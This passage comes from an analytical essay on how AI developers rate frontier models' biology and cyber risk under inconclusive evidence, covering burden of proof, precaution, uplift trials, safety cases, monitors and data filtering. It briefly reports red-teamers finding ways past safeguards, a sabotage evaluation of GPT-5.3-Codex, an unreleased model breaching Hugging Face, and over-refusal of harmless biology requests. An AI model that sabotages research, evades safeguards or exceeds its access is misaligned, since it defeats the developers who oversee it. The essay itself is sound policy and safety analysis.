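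These simplifications could bias the result in either direction. They make the work easier, so a 6% success rate on the stand-in tasks does not mean that 6% of novices could make a weapon. But they also remove planning and preparation, where an LLM might help most.

The participants also differed from the people the High threshold is meant to guard against. They received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study, and many were new to asking LLMs for this kind of help. Someone determined to cause harm might work for a year, get better at questioning models and keep going after many failures. METR notes that trials may understate what models can do in practice, both for this reason and because people may build better tools around a model months after its release.

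As a rule of thumb, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that the group with the model should contain at least 100 people if attackers are persistent enough to have only a 1% chance of giving up after each failure. A group that size is meant to let researchers see successes that happen about 1% of the time, but the chance of seeing at least one is only 63%. A 95% chance requires about 300 people.

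Rarer successes are even harder to detect. If a model raised the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, a group of 77 people using it would still have about a two-in-three chance of containing no successes. Averages also hide the most capable users. In Active Site's trial, the rate for completing all three core tasks was several times what it would have been if success on each task were independent. This is partly because some tasks depended on others, but probably also because the same few able people succeeded at everything. A model that helped only such people could matter a great deal but hardly change the group's average.

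Trials are also slow. Active Site finished its laboratory work on 22 August 2025 and published the results on 18 February 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to METR, four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Anthropic has since run a written trial with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, but the participants were biologists with doctorates.

The delay matters more for a reassuring result than for an alarming one. If a trial shows that o3 helps novices substantially, a more capable successor probably does too. But a finding that o3 helps them little may not hold for the successor, especially if its developers have fixed the errors that held the novices back.

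The trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and cost $1.9 million. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial with 560 people would cost about $7 million, though METR says most costs are fixed. In its commentary, METR proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. The proposal covers only releases that a developer can reverse, which excludes open-weight models.

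## What the cases imply about the burden of proof

Trials like Active Site's take too long to settle a model's rating before release, so developers usually have to decide while the evidence is inconclusive. They have done so under quite different rules:

| Model | Claim at issue | Who had to show what | Stated reason | Cost of the rating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Past the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic had to show that this was unlikely | Could not clearly rule it out | Stronger protection against misuse and theft | Released with safeguards, status undetermined |
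| ChatGPT agent | High in biology | No written rule for doubtful cases | Small gains can add up | Safeguards that also block some harmless requests | Released as High, without proof |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | At the critical level for weapons of mass destruction | Nobody, since an alert leads to more study | Reached the alert threshold | Blocking and monitoring | Released with safeguards, status undetermined |
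| gpt-oss | Below High in biology, even after hostile retraining | OpenAI had to show that the capability was absent | Weaker than o3 | A High rating would probably have prevented the release | Released as below High |
| GPT-5 thinking | High in biology | No written rule for doubtful cases | Readiness for future updates | Safeguards extended to the API | Released as High, and later models kept the rating |
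| GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | OpenAI needed a failed test to keep it below High | Passed all three tests | Monitoring, identity checks, rerouted requests | Released as High, without proof |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Doubt was enough at first, then OpenAI produced evidence | Could not rule it out, then working attacks | Paused work and a delayed release | Judged Critical after 25 days, then released |

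All seven models reached the public. A strict rating would probably have prevented the release of only one, gpt-oss, which is also the only one its developer found to be below the threshold.

### Two questions inside "a precautionary approach"

When OpenAI says it is taking a precautionary approach, it merges the burden of proof with the standard of proof, which lawyers treat separately. The burden determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard determines how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. In English and American courts, the side bringing a case usually has the burden in both civil and criminal trials, but the standard is much higher in criminal trials.

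With made-up standards, the two questions combine like this:

| Who has the burden | Standard they must meet | When the developer treats the model as High |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever says it is High | More likely than not | Its chance of being High is above 50% |
| Whoever says it is High | 95% sure | Its chance is at least 95% |
| Whoever says it is not High | More likely than not | Its chance is 50% or more |
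| Whoever says it is not High | 98% sure | Its chance is above 2% |

If the standard is "more likely than not", the burden of proof affects the rating only when a model is exactly as likely to be High as not. Under the two strict standards, it determines the rating of every model whose chance of being High is between 2% and 95%.

A strict burden of proof can achieve little if weak evidence is enough to meet it. Anthropic had to show that Claude Sonnet 4 was unlikely to have reached the ASL-3 threshold, and it concluded that it had shown this despite the model's inconclusive scores on both long virology tasks. OpenAI changed the burden in biology between April and July 2025, when it began rating models High if it could not show that they lacked the capability, but it has never stated how strong the evidence for such a lack must be.

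### Whether the rating is an argument from ignorance

An argument from ignorance treats a lack of evidence against a claim as proof of the claim, or a lack of evidence for it as proof that it is false. Both forms are tempting here:

- OpenAI can't rule out that the model is High, so it is High.
- OpenAI has no definitive evidence that the model is High, so it is not High.

Neither conclusion follows. But the philosopher Douglas Walton argued in *Arguments from Ignorance* (1996) that such reasoning is not always a fallacy. It can be reasonable after a search that would probably have found the evidence if the claim were true. If an airport's complete departures board lists no flight to Rome, a traveller can conclude that there isn't one.

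OpenAI's cybersecurity tests were meant to justify this kind of inference. A High model should pass all three, so a failure is a good reason to think that a model is not High. In biology in the summer of 2025, OpenAI's search for evidence was not thorough enough to show whether ChatGPT agent was High. OpenAI had not run a laboratory trial of the agent with novices, so it would probably have lacked definitive evidence even if the agent had been High, and would have had trouble showing that the agent was below High if it had been. OpenAI could therefore infer almost nothing about what the agent could do from the lack of definitive evidence.

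Walton also connected these arguments with presumptions, which people act on provisionally until they learn more. One rule of gun safety, for example, is to treat every gun as loaded until you have checked it. Someone who follows the rule doesn't have to believe that the gun is loaded, and hasn't made a mistake if it turns out to be empty.

OpenAI's decision makes most sense as a presumption of this kind:

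1. There is a real chance that the model is High.
2. If it is, the safeguards would prevent serious harm.
3. That chance of preventing harm is worth more than the safeguards cost.
4. Therefore OpenAI should act as if the model were High.

The conclusion is about whether to apply High safeguards, so it can be right even if the model is not High. But the first premise needs positive evidence, which OpenAI had for ChatGPT agent. Without that requirement, even the weak chatbots of 2022 would need High safeguards, since nobody has run a trial to prove that they were below High.

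OpenAI has not always distinguished between deciding how to treat a model and establishing what it can do. In its system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI compared the agent's safety training with that of o4-mini, which it described as "not a High capability model in biology". That was a confident description of a model that OpenAI had merely not rated High, since it had placed its models of that generation on the cusp of High.

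### Comparing the costs of the two errors

The third premise depends on a comparison of costs. Let *p* be the probability that the model is High, *H* the harm that the safeguards would avert if it is, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. They are worth applying if:

*p* × *H* > *C*

or, dividing both sides by *H*, if *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If the safeguards cost 1 and would avert a harm of 50, the cut-off is 1/50, or 2%. A model with a 3% chance of being High should then get the safeguards, because the expected benefit is 1.5 and the cost is 1. The developer can apply them while believing that the model is almost certainly not High.

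This is a simpler form of the rule used earlier for the gpt-oss models, with *F* equal to 1 and *M* equal to 49 (the harm of 50 minus the 1 saved by not using the safeguards).

*H* is the harm that the safeguards would prevent, not all the harm the model could do. If the safeguards would stop only half of the total harm, *H* falls to 25 and the cut-off rises to 4%. Safeguards that don't work are not worth applying at any probability, and a developer with no others would have to consider withholding the model.

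The rule also explains how OpenAI could consistently say both that it lacked definitive evidence of the capability and that it could not rule the capability out. If, for example, OpenAI considered a capability ruled out when its probability was below 2% and the evidence definitive at 95%, both statements would be true of every model in between. A model with a 3% chance of being High and one with a 90% chance would get the same safeguards and could get the same explanation, so a reader learns very little about the model from these two statements alone.

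OpenAI could narrow this range for its readers. In its May 2026 policy, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. It has not published such estimates for the models it rated High as a precaution. The estimates would be rough, and a precise-looking figure could mislead people, but even "probably not" or "more likely than not" would be more informative than "cannot rule out".

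The rule can still be used when experts disagree about *p*. Suppose one expert puts the chance at 0.5% and another at 20%, and the developer doesn't know which to trust. With a cut-off of 2%, the developer should apply the safeguards if it gives the second expert more than about a 1-in-13 chance of being right, because the weighted average of their estimates is then above 2%.

Very large harms are more of a problem. If *H* were a million times *C*, a one-in-a-million chance would be enough, and nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably, so almost any model could qualify. Critics have long made a similar complaint about the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious threats before they have proof.

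### Precaution against the risks of precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against taking any unproven risk forbids them all. The rule seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

Sunstein's objection to precaution applies to AI and biology. Releasing a model without safeguards might help someone make a weapon, while restricting it might delay a vaccine. A rule against any option whose harm can't be ruled out would forbid both. Sunstein still supported a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

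Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, defended a broader version in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) but required precautions to be proportionate. A precaution must be consistent, meaning that the standard used to justify it must not also count against it. It should also be efficient, meaning that it is the least burdensome one that would work.

To meet the consistency requirement, OpenAI must apply the same standard of evidence to the harm its safeguards might cause as to the harm they are meant to prevent. A merely conceivable harm is not a reason to adopt safeguards against a weapon or to drop them for fear of delaying a vaccine. Giving vetted researchers fuller access reduces the potential harm from safeguards, because the safeguards then have less effect on the people most likely to do useful work.

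Efficiency is harder for a company that uses one label to switch on a whole package of safeguards. Suppose the package from the earlier example, with a cost of 1 and an averted harm of 50, has two parts:

| Safeguard | Cost | Harm averted if the model is High | Cut-off | Expected benefit at a 3% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 0.2 | 30 | 0.7% | 0.9 |
| Refusing detailed help with sensitive biology | 0.8 | 20 | 4% | 0.6 |
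| Both together | 1 | 50 | 2% | 1.5 |

At a 3% chance that the model has High capability, the package's expected benefit exceeds its downside, but only because the expected benefit of monitoring is so much larger than its downside. The refusals have a downside of 0.8 and an expected benefit of 0.6, so the developer would do better to use monitoring alone. OpenAI wrote in version 2 of its framework that its Safety Advisory Group would strive to keep further actions "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which fits Steel's idea of efficiency. A High rating makes this harder if everyone expects it to bring the same safeguards each time.

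The philosopher Per Sandin and several colleagues defended the principle in *Five Charges Against the Precautionary Principle* (2002). One charge was that it is absolutist, because almost anything might turn out to be dangerous. They answered that people can limit precaution to plausible threats rather than merely conceivable ones. That limit also addresses the problem of tiny probabilities multiplied by enormous harms, although people will disagree about which threats are plausible.

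OpenAI's framework already has limits of this kind. OpenAI tracks a capability category only if it can identify a causal pathway to severe harm, and it applies the framework to a new deployment only if the model has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover. "Unable to rule out" has no such limit. OpenAI could add one by treating a model as High only when there is specific evidence of the capability and OpenAI's tests can't rule it out. This rule would fit ChatGPT agent fairly well and exclude the weak chatbots of 2022.

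### What the label hides and whom it burdens

It is easy to mistake a precautionary rating for a finding that a model has the capability. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it said in a blog post that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that it was the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). Fortune took the rating to mean that OpenAI believed the model was good enough to be dangerous, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI had made in the blog post.

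OpenAI stated clearly in the system card that it was unsure whether the model had reached High capability, but most people will hear only the label. A separate name such as "High (precautionary)" would take almost no effort to add and would be harder to misreport. It would also help later, when OpenAI wants to tell governments or competitors that a danger is no longer hypothetical.

Much of the harm from a mistaken High rating falls on legitimate biologists. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent never to give detailed, practical help with a category of sensitive biology that can include work on vaccines and medicines. Sixteen red-teamers with relevant doctorates sent OpenAI 179 reports about the agent, 25 of which flagged it as needlessly cautious in harmless conversations. The testers were not ordinary users, so these numbers don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

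The biology monitor's alarms are probably false more often in real use than in OpenAI's tests, where about a third were false. The test set was deliberately difficult, but real conversations probably contain far fewer dangerous requests, and when dangerous requests are very rare, even a small error rate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 out of a million biology conversations are dangerous, and that the monitor catches 84% of them but flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would raise 84 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The 84% comes from OpenAI's tests, and the other figures are invented.

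Security researchers had a similar problem with GPT-5.3-Codex. On difficult test prompts, OpenAI found that only 37% of its monitor's alarms about users' requests were correct, and 24% of those about the model's replies. OpenAI had set its monitors to catch as much as possible and accepted that they would interfere with some safe uses.

OpenAI's answer for biologists was a trusted access programme, which would let vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences get detailed help while blocking work on weapons. This is the right kind of remedy, because it makes the safeguards less of an obstacle to legitimate research without removing them for everyone. But OpenAI was still building the programme when it launched ChatGPT agent. Teran, who praised the rating, asked how OpenAI would vet researchers and balance their needs against security. A small laboratory without a compliance department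 may find it harder to qualify than a large drug company, even if its work is just as valuable.

The rating could also serve as advertising. A company that calls its product dangerously capable is also calling it capable, and Altman announced the GPT-5.3-Codex rating himself. But a rating is more believable when the company gives something up because of it. For Astra, OpenAI delayed the release and paused some of its own work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. Some of this was a response to the breach rather than the rating, but sacrifices on this scale still make publicity a less likely motive.

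The reply is weaker for the later biology ratings, because OpenAI had already built the safeguards and another High rating required little more from the company. The ratings may still be sincere, but outsiders can't infer much about how concerned OpenAI really is from its willingness to give them.

### The developer as judge of its own doubt

Under a precautionary rule, the rating depends on how much doubt the developer says it has. OpenAI sells the model, and it also runs most of the tests, interprets them and makes the final decision. Outsiders can dispute a test score, but they would struggle to prove that OpenAI was less certain than it claimed.

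OpenAI's precautionary ratings went against its immediate interest, so they are not examples of the usual worry that a company will find too little danger in its own products. But OpenAI's freedom to decide doubtful cases also lets it decide them in its own favour when caution would be expensive, and readers might not be able to tell from its published reasoning.

The framework contains some checks, but none lets an outsider overturn a rating. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, and employees can report suspected violations. OpenAI also promises outside tests of a model's capabilities, but only if it thinks a deployment warrants them and if they are available and feasible.

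Some of OpenAI's other claims are even harder to check. In *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards*, Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI's standard for security controls at the High level was too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim that the company had met it. If so, a High rating may commit OpenAI to less than it seems to, even if the company tested the model carefully.

### The burden in an inability safety case

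Companies in other dangerous industries often have to argue that their systems are safe before operating them. They do this by writing a safety case, which OpenAI describes as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk. OpenAI calls safety cases for AI training an "aspirational north star" because it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

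*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that a developer could make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy enough not to cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. In an inability argument, the whole burden of proof is on the developer, which must show that the dangerous capability is absent. If the evidence is inconclusive, the argument fails.

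Arthur Goemans and colleagues worked out what this would take for cyberattacks in *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI: A Cyber Inability Argument* (2024). The developer has to support a chain of claims:

1. It has identified the realistic ways in which the model could contribute to serious harm.
2. It has chosen test tasks that stand in for the skills needed in each of them.
3. It has run the tests under conditions that would bring out the model's full ability.
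4. The model performed too poorly on those tasks to pose an unacceptable risk.

Even if a model's scores are low, a developer can't rely on the argument unless it can defend every one of these claims. OpenAI's case for gpt-oss was strongest on elicitation and weakest on whether the scores were low enough.

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.3-Codex's ability to sabotage AI research, and the model scored an average of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo noted that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability to cause harm.

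A developer that cannot show its model is too weak to be dangerous can fall back on a precautionary High rating, but it then has to show that its safeguards are strong enough. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend releasing a High model once the group is "confident" that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk.

The claim about safeguards is also a claim that something is absent. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI claimed that with its safeguards in place, "users cannot cause severe harm" in the ways its threat model describes. To support this, it had people try to break the safeguards. Of the red-teamers' 179 reports, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk, and OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was allowed. The research organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours on the agent and found three weaknesses, each of which let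 an attack past some of the defences but not all.

Patching every known attack does not show that no others exist, so OpenAI faces a milder form of the problem it had with capability. It is milder because testers can attack the real product rather than a stand-in, and can repeat the test after each repair. OpenAI can also detect misuse after release and ban the user.

Clymer and colleagues also proposed that someone other than the developer write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, which reviewers would weigh against the developer's safety case. For a precautionary rating, this would let readers compare the best evidence that a model is High with the best evidence that it isn't, and see where the remaining doubt came from.

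### Whether OpenAI has to be cautious

*Dimensions of the Precautionary Principle* (Sandin, 1999) divides precautionary rules into four parts: a threat, a level of uncertainty, an action, and a command that determines whether the action is mandatory. OpenAI has described the threat and the action in some detail, but the level of uncertainty only vaguely. Neither version 2 of the framework nor the May 2026 policy includes a command to treat a model as High when its capability is in doubt, so the precautionary rating is optional under both.

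European rules come closer to making the precautionary rating a duty. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but OpenAI has signed it, and companies use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories agree to define risk tiers and to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They also agree to add a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that tests failed to bring out a model's full ability. A signatory therefore can't ignore its doubt, but the code does not require it to treat every model it is unsure about as having reached the next tier. OpenAI's policy presents the precautionary rating as one example of a safety margin.

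California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Each company decides what its framework contains, so the law makes OpenAI's promises legally binding but adds no rule about inconclusive evidence. OpenAI can also change its policy, though it promises to publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days.

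Within weeks, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework lists safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, before large-scale use inside the company. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said the model "did not demonstrate" this ability in the company's tests, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

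OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The condition about autonomy appears in the description of the risk, not in the list of required safeguards, which favours the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI can fairly answer that the safeguards are meant to address that risk. But Stein-Perlman had called the triggers for these safeguards ambiguous in July 2025, more than six months before the release, so OpenAI had time to clarify them.

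The dispute is also about who has to prove what. OpenAI used three different rules for the same model:

| Ability | What OpenAI concluded | How it resolved the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Could not rule out High | Treated the model as High |
| AI self-improvement | Could rule out High, since two tests showed no clear gain over earlier models | No High rating needed |
| Long-range autonomy | The model did not demonstrate it | Did not apply the extra safeguards |

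OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. By the reasoning it used for cybersecurity, it should have asked whether those tests could rule out autonomy. The framework also suggests this standard, because it allows a developer to cite a lack of autonomy as a protection if tests show that the model "cannot act autonomously". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove this, since an earlier, less advanced model had already led the field in completing tasks on its own. OpenAI may still have been right about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it applied a less cautious standard to autonomy than to cybersecurity.

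The California attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. In July 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again asking whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguards.

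## What evidence could reverse a High rating

OpenAI has detailed rules for what happens when a model reaches High, but hardly any for how a model could lose that rating. It does not appear to have withdrawn any of its precautionary biology ratings. ConductAtlas recorded that OpenAI left the original sentence about missing evidence unchanged when it edited its web page on GPT-5's system card in September 2026.

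### What the written rules say

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no standard of evidence for withdrawing a rating and no date for reviewing one, but it doesn't forbid withdrawal. The Safety Advisory Group could find that a new model is below High even if its predecessor was rated High, and OpenAI's leadership or board could reverse an earlier decision.

If OpenAI has found a model to be below High, a footnote ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for models that OpenAI fine-tunes, compresses or distils from it (trains on its outputs), unless OpenAI has reason to believe that their capability has increased significantly. OpenAI has no corresponding rule for models derived from a High model, but most of them have kept the rating.

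The May 2026 policy adds regular reviews, but they are meant to find risks that OpenAI has underestimated. At least every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its risk report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if, for example, a model's capabilities have not materially changed or a more capable model is due within a month. OpenAI may also run lighter tests to see whether a model needs more safeguards, but it doesn't mention testing whether a model needs fewer. It does promise to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk "may no longer hold", but that promise doesn't cover its reasons for rating a model High.

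In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that laboratory studies might change the biology rating, but did not specify what result would be enough.

Anthropic was more explicit when it provisionally applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, saying that it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. The evidence that its policy then required to keep a model under the lighter ASL-2 safeguards could in principle also have returned Opus 4 to them. But Anthropic had still not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold when it replaced that policy in February 2026.

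Google DeepMind treats its alerts only as a reason to investigate, so it had no rating to withdraw when it reached a reassuring conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in cybersecurity.

### Relaxing the safeguards but keeping the rating

Withdrawing a High rating would end OpenAI's obligation to have High safeguards, though the company could keep them voluntarily, as it did with the biological monitor on o3. The framework's marginal-risk clause does the reverse, letting OpenAI reduce the safeguards while the model remains High. It applies if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then meet three conditions:

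- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman welcomed the clause. He didn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its competitors, but he thought a promise to say so publicly and share evidence was better than the alternative. He also thought the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

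The clause would be hard to use in biology. OpenAI has rated its models High because it couldn't rule the capability out, but to relax its safeguards it must rigorously confirm that a competitor's model has the capability. Showing that the competitor's model matches GPT-5 thinking would not be enough, since OpenAI never established that GPT-5 thinking has the capability.

OpenAI may have an easier way to reach the same result. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it already considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the threshold. The group could find weaker safeguards sufficient because of that baseline risk, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether it would then have to meet the conditions in the marginal-risk clause.

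### How strong the evidence would have to be

Most ways of reversing ChatGPT agent's High rating would involve showing that the evidence rules out High capability. How low the probability of High capability must fall depends on how much harm would come from wrongly keeping the rating and from wrongly removing it. In the earlier example, the safeguards were no longer justified once the chance that the model was High fell to 2%.

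The more likely OpenAI thinks it is that a model is High, the stronger the evidence it needs to reverse the rating. Suppose it puts the chance at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. To reverse the rating, the odds have to fall to 1 to 49, a 2% chance. A single result can do this only if it is at least 49/4, or about 12, times as likely to come from a model below High as from a High one. If OpenAI starts at 50%, the result has to be at least 49 times as likely.

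### Failing a test that a High model should pass

In the invented cybersecurity example, a model below High was 25 times as likely to fail the test as a model at High. A failed test would be enough to reverse the rating if the initial chance that the model was High was 20%, but not if it was 50%.

OpenAI hasn't said which biology tests a High model must pass, but it does rely on low scores for the next level up, Critical. It gave Astra four tests related to the Critical threshold, which asked the model to predict the results of biological experiments. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. The same rule for High would require a model to score below the threshold on all four High tests.

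Astra is above the threshold on three of the four tests if its refusals count as correct answers. OpenAI is considering retiring two of those three because they may no longer distinguish between its best models. That would leave only the virology test, which Astra passes, and ProtocolQA, which it fails. The case for the High rating would then look weaker, even though Astra's capability would not have changed.

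ProtocolQA is the most obvious candidate for a rule-out test. Astra scores below its indicative threshold even when refusals count as correct, so if OpenAI required models to reach that threshold to be rated High, it would have to rate Astra below High immediately.

But that threshold is the score of an 80th-percentile expert, and a model that only matches the median expert might still give a novice a lot of help. If, for example, 70% of High models and 50% of models below High would pass ProtocolQA, a failure would be about 1.7 times as likely from a model below High, far short of the factor of 12.

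A low score can also reflect the test more than the model's capability. On one of OpenAI's older tests for Critical, since retired, Astra scored 0% while its weaker predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.6%. A helpful-only version of Astra also scored 0%, so refusals don't explain the result.

### A trial that excludes meaningful help

A laboratory trial would directly measure how much the model helps people. The trial described earlier, with about 280 people per group, would have an 80% chance of a reassuring result if the model had no effect, which is 16 times the 5% chance if the model raised success by five percentage points. A reassuring result would therefore be enough to reverse the rating of a model that had a 20% chance of being High before the trial. If that chance were 50%, the researchers could reduce the 5% chance of a falsely reassuring result to 1%, which would take about 450 people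 per group.

The participants would need a version of the model that does not refuse, and the doubts about stand-in tasks and determined attackers would remain.

OpenAI had good reasons not to lower its ratings after Active Site's trial, which tested older models and was too small to exclude a moderate effect. But OpenAI has not said whether a larger trial with the same result would have been enough for a lower rating.

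### Retraining that still falls short

Stein-Perlman pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that a test gives only a lower bound on capability, while a company needs an upper bound to show that its model is safe. He suggested adding a safety buffer, a conservative estimate of how much the score could rise with better elicitation. The buffer addresses the part of OpenAI's argument that depends on what users might later get out of the model.

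OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss gives some idea of how large the buffer should be. If the buffer allowed for a second gain as large as the one from fine-tuning, the model would still be about 24 points below the expert threshold on ProtocolQA and 8 points below it on TroubleshootingBench.

OpenAI could do the same with the models it hosts, but this would probably not reverse the High rating for its newest ones. GPT-6 Luna, which has the weakest biology scores of its generation, is already above the threshold on TroubleshootingBench without any fine-tuning for misuse. GPT-5 thinking would have had a better chance, since it scored close to o3 on the troubleshooting tests. Even a model that stayed below every threshold could become more useful with better supporting software, and fine-tuning doesn't measure that effect.

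### Removing the knowledge from the model

A developer could also try to build a model that never learned the dangerous material. This would challenge the assumption that a new model is at least as capable in biology as earlier models that were close to the High threshold.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology texts with possible harmful uses from the data before training models on it. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on knowledge someone would need to pose a biological threat. Models trained on the filtered data did much worse on these questions, with no notable loss of general knowledge.

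The researchers then imitated an attacker by fine-tuning the filtered models on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant documents. According to O'Brien, the lead author, the models' scores improved but stayed well below those of a model trained on unfiltered data. The filtered models resisted this attack much better than models with existing safeguards added after training.

Stephen Casper, a co-author, made a stronger claim in a University of Oxford press release (2025), saying that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This overstates the result, since the model did recover some of the knowledge, and an attacker with more data might recover more.

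The experiment also measured only a proxy for dangerous ability. EleutherAI, a research group that helped run the study, explains in its account, *Deep Ignorance*, that the filtered knowledge is not unsafe in itself. A low score on questions about that knowledge does not show that a model could not help a novice whose experiment had failed. The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and a larger model that reasons at length might work out some of what was filtered out of its training data.

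Anthropic tried a similar method in 2025, removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On a test of harmful knowledge, the part of the model's score above random guessing fell by about a third, and the model kept its useful abilities. A reduction of that size may be a worthwhile safeguard, but it leaves most of the measured knowledge in place.

A developer that filters its training data has to show that the filter worked. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but the model still did no worse than o4-mini on biology tests. The filter may have removed the wrong texts, or the tests may measure skills that a model can learn from other texts.

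For ChatGPT agent, the greatest difficulty is that models trained on filtered data can still use information they are given. O'Brien and colleagues found that other defences reduced this problem, but none withstood an attack combining fine-tuning with supplied documents. Since ChatGPT agent was good at finding and combining scattered sources, a version trained on filtered data could look up much of what it had not learned. To support a lower rating, OpenAI would have to test that version with its browser on.

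OpenAI would have to train a new model to show that data filtering had removed the capability, since it can't filter the data of a model it has already trained. Even then, it might not lower the rating, because it lists data filtering among the safeguards for a High model. It could rate a successfully filtered model High and count the filtering as a good safeguard, or it could say that the model lacks the capability. The second description is more accurate if the knowledge is still missing after someone has retrained the model to try to restore it.

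### Changing the threshold

OpenAI could also lower a rating by defining High more precisely, without learning anything new about the model. Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that High might mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat or enabling 100% of them. A numerical definition would make it possible to test the premise that a model is "on the cusp".

The number would also largely determine whether a model counted as High. If High meant a rise of at least 10 percentage points in novices' success, Active Site's results would already be good evidence that the models of mid-2025 fell short on the tasks it tested. If it meant a rise of one in a thousand, no affordable trial could rule it out. The baseline matters just as much. If OpenAI changed the baseline from the tools of 2021 to the chatbots of 2026, a model that greatly helped novices might add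 too little to what was already available to count as High.

OpenAI has made changes of this kind before. In version 2 of the framework, it stopped tracking persuasion because it decided the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics, partly because it could not fully study them without classified information. Both changes may have been sensible, but neither was evidence that any model had become less capable.

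A clearer biology threshold would be an improvement even if it lowered some ratings. Readers could trust it more if OpenAI chose it before seeing the next model's results and also applied it to older models. Anthropic's revision of its CB-2 threshold two weeks before it released Mythos 5 shows that a late change can look suspicious even when there are good reasons for it.

### How the two original arguments would fare

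OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High because small gains might already have carried it across the threshold, and GPT-5 thinking mainly to be ready for updates. The same evidence affects the two arguments differently:

| Evidence | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 thinking |
|---|---|---|
| A failed rule-out test | Would defeat the argument if High models rarely fail | Would have to show a gap too wide for updates to close |
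| A large trial that finds little help | Would defeat it, apart from doubts about the stand-in tasks | Would leave it intact if the model is just below High |
| Malicious fine-tuning that falls short | Would weaken it considerably | Would measure what misusers could add, not what OpenAI could |
| Filtered training data | Would do little unless the model also failed with its browser | Would matter only if OpenAI filtered the data for later models too |
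| A higher threshold | Would defeat it if the agent were clearly below | Would defeat it only if the expected updates were below as well |

Evidence about OpenAI could undermine the readiness argument more easily than evidence about biology. The argument would fail if OpenAI stopped updating the model, as it eventually does with every model it replaces. It also depends on safeguards taking a long time to prepare, which was truer in August 2025 than it is now. OpenAI has since run them on many models and could probably apply them to another quickly, which would give it less reason to rate a model High before the model reaches the threshold.

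### Whether an irreversible rating is a finding

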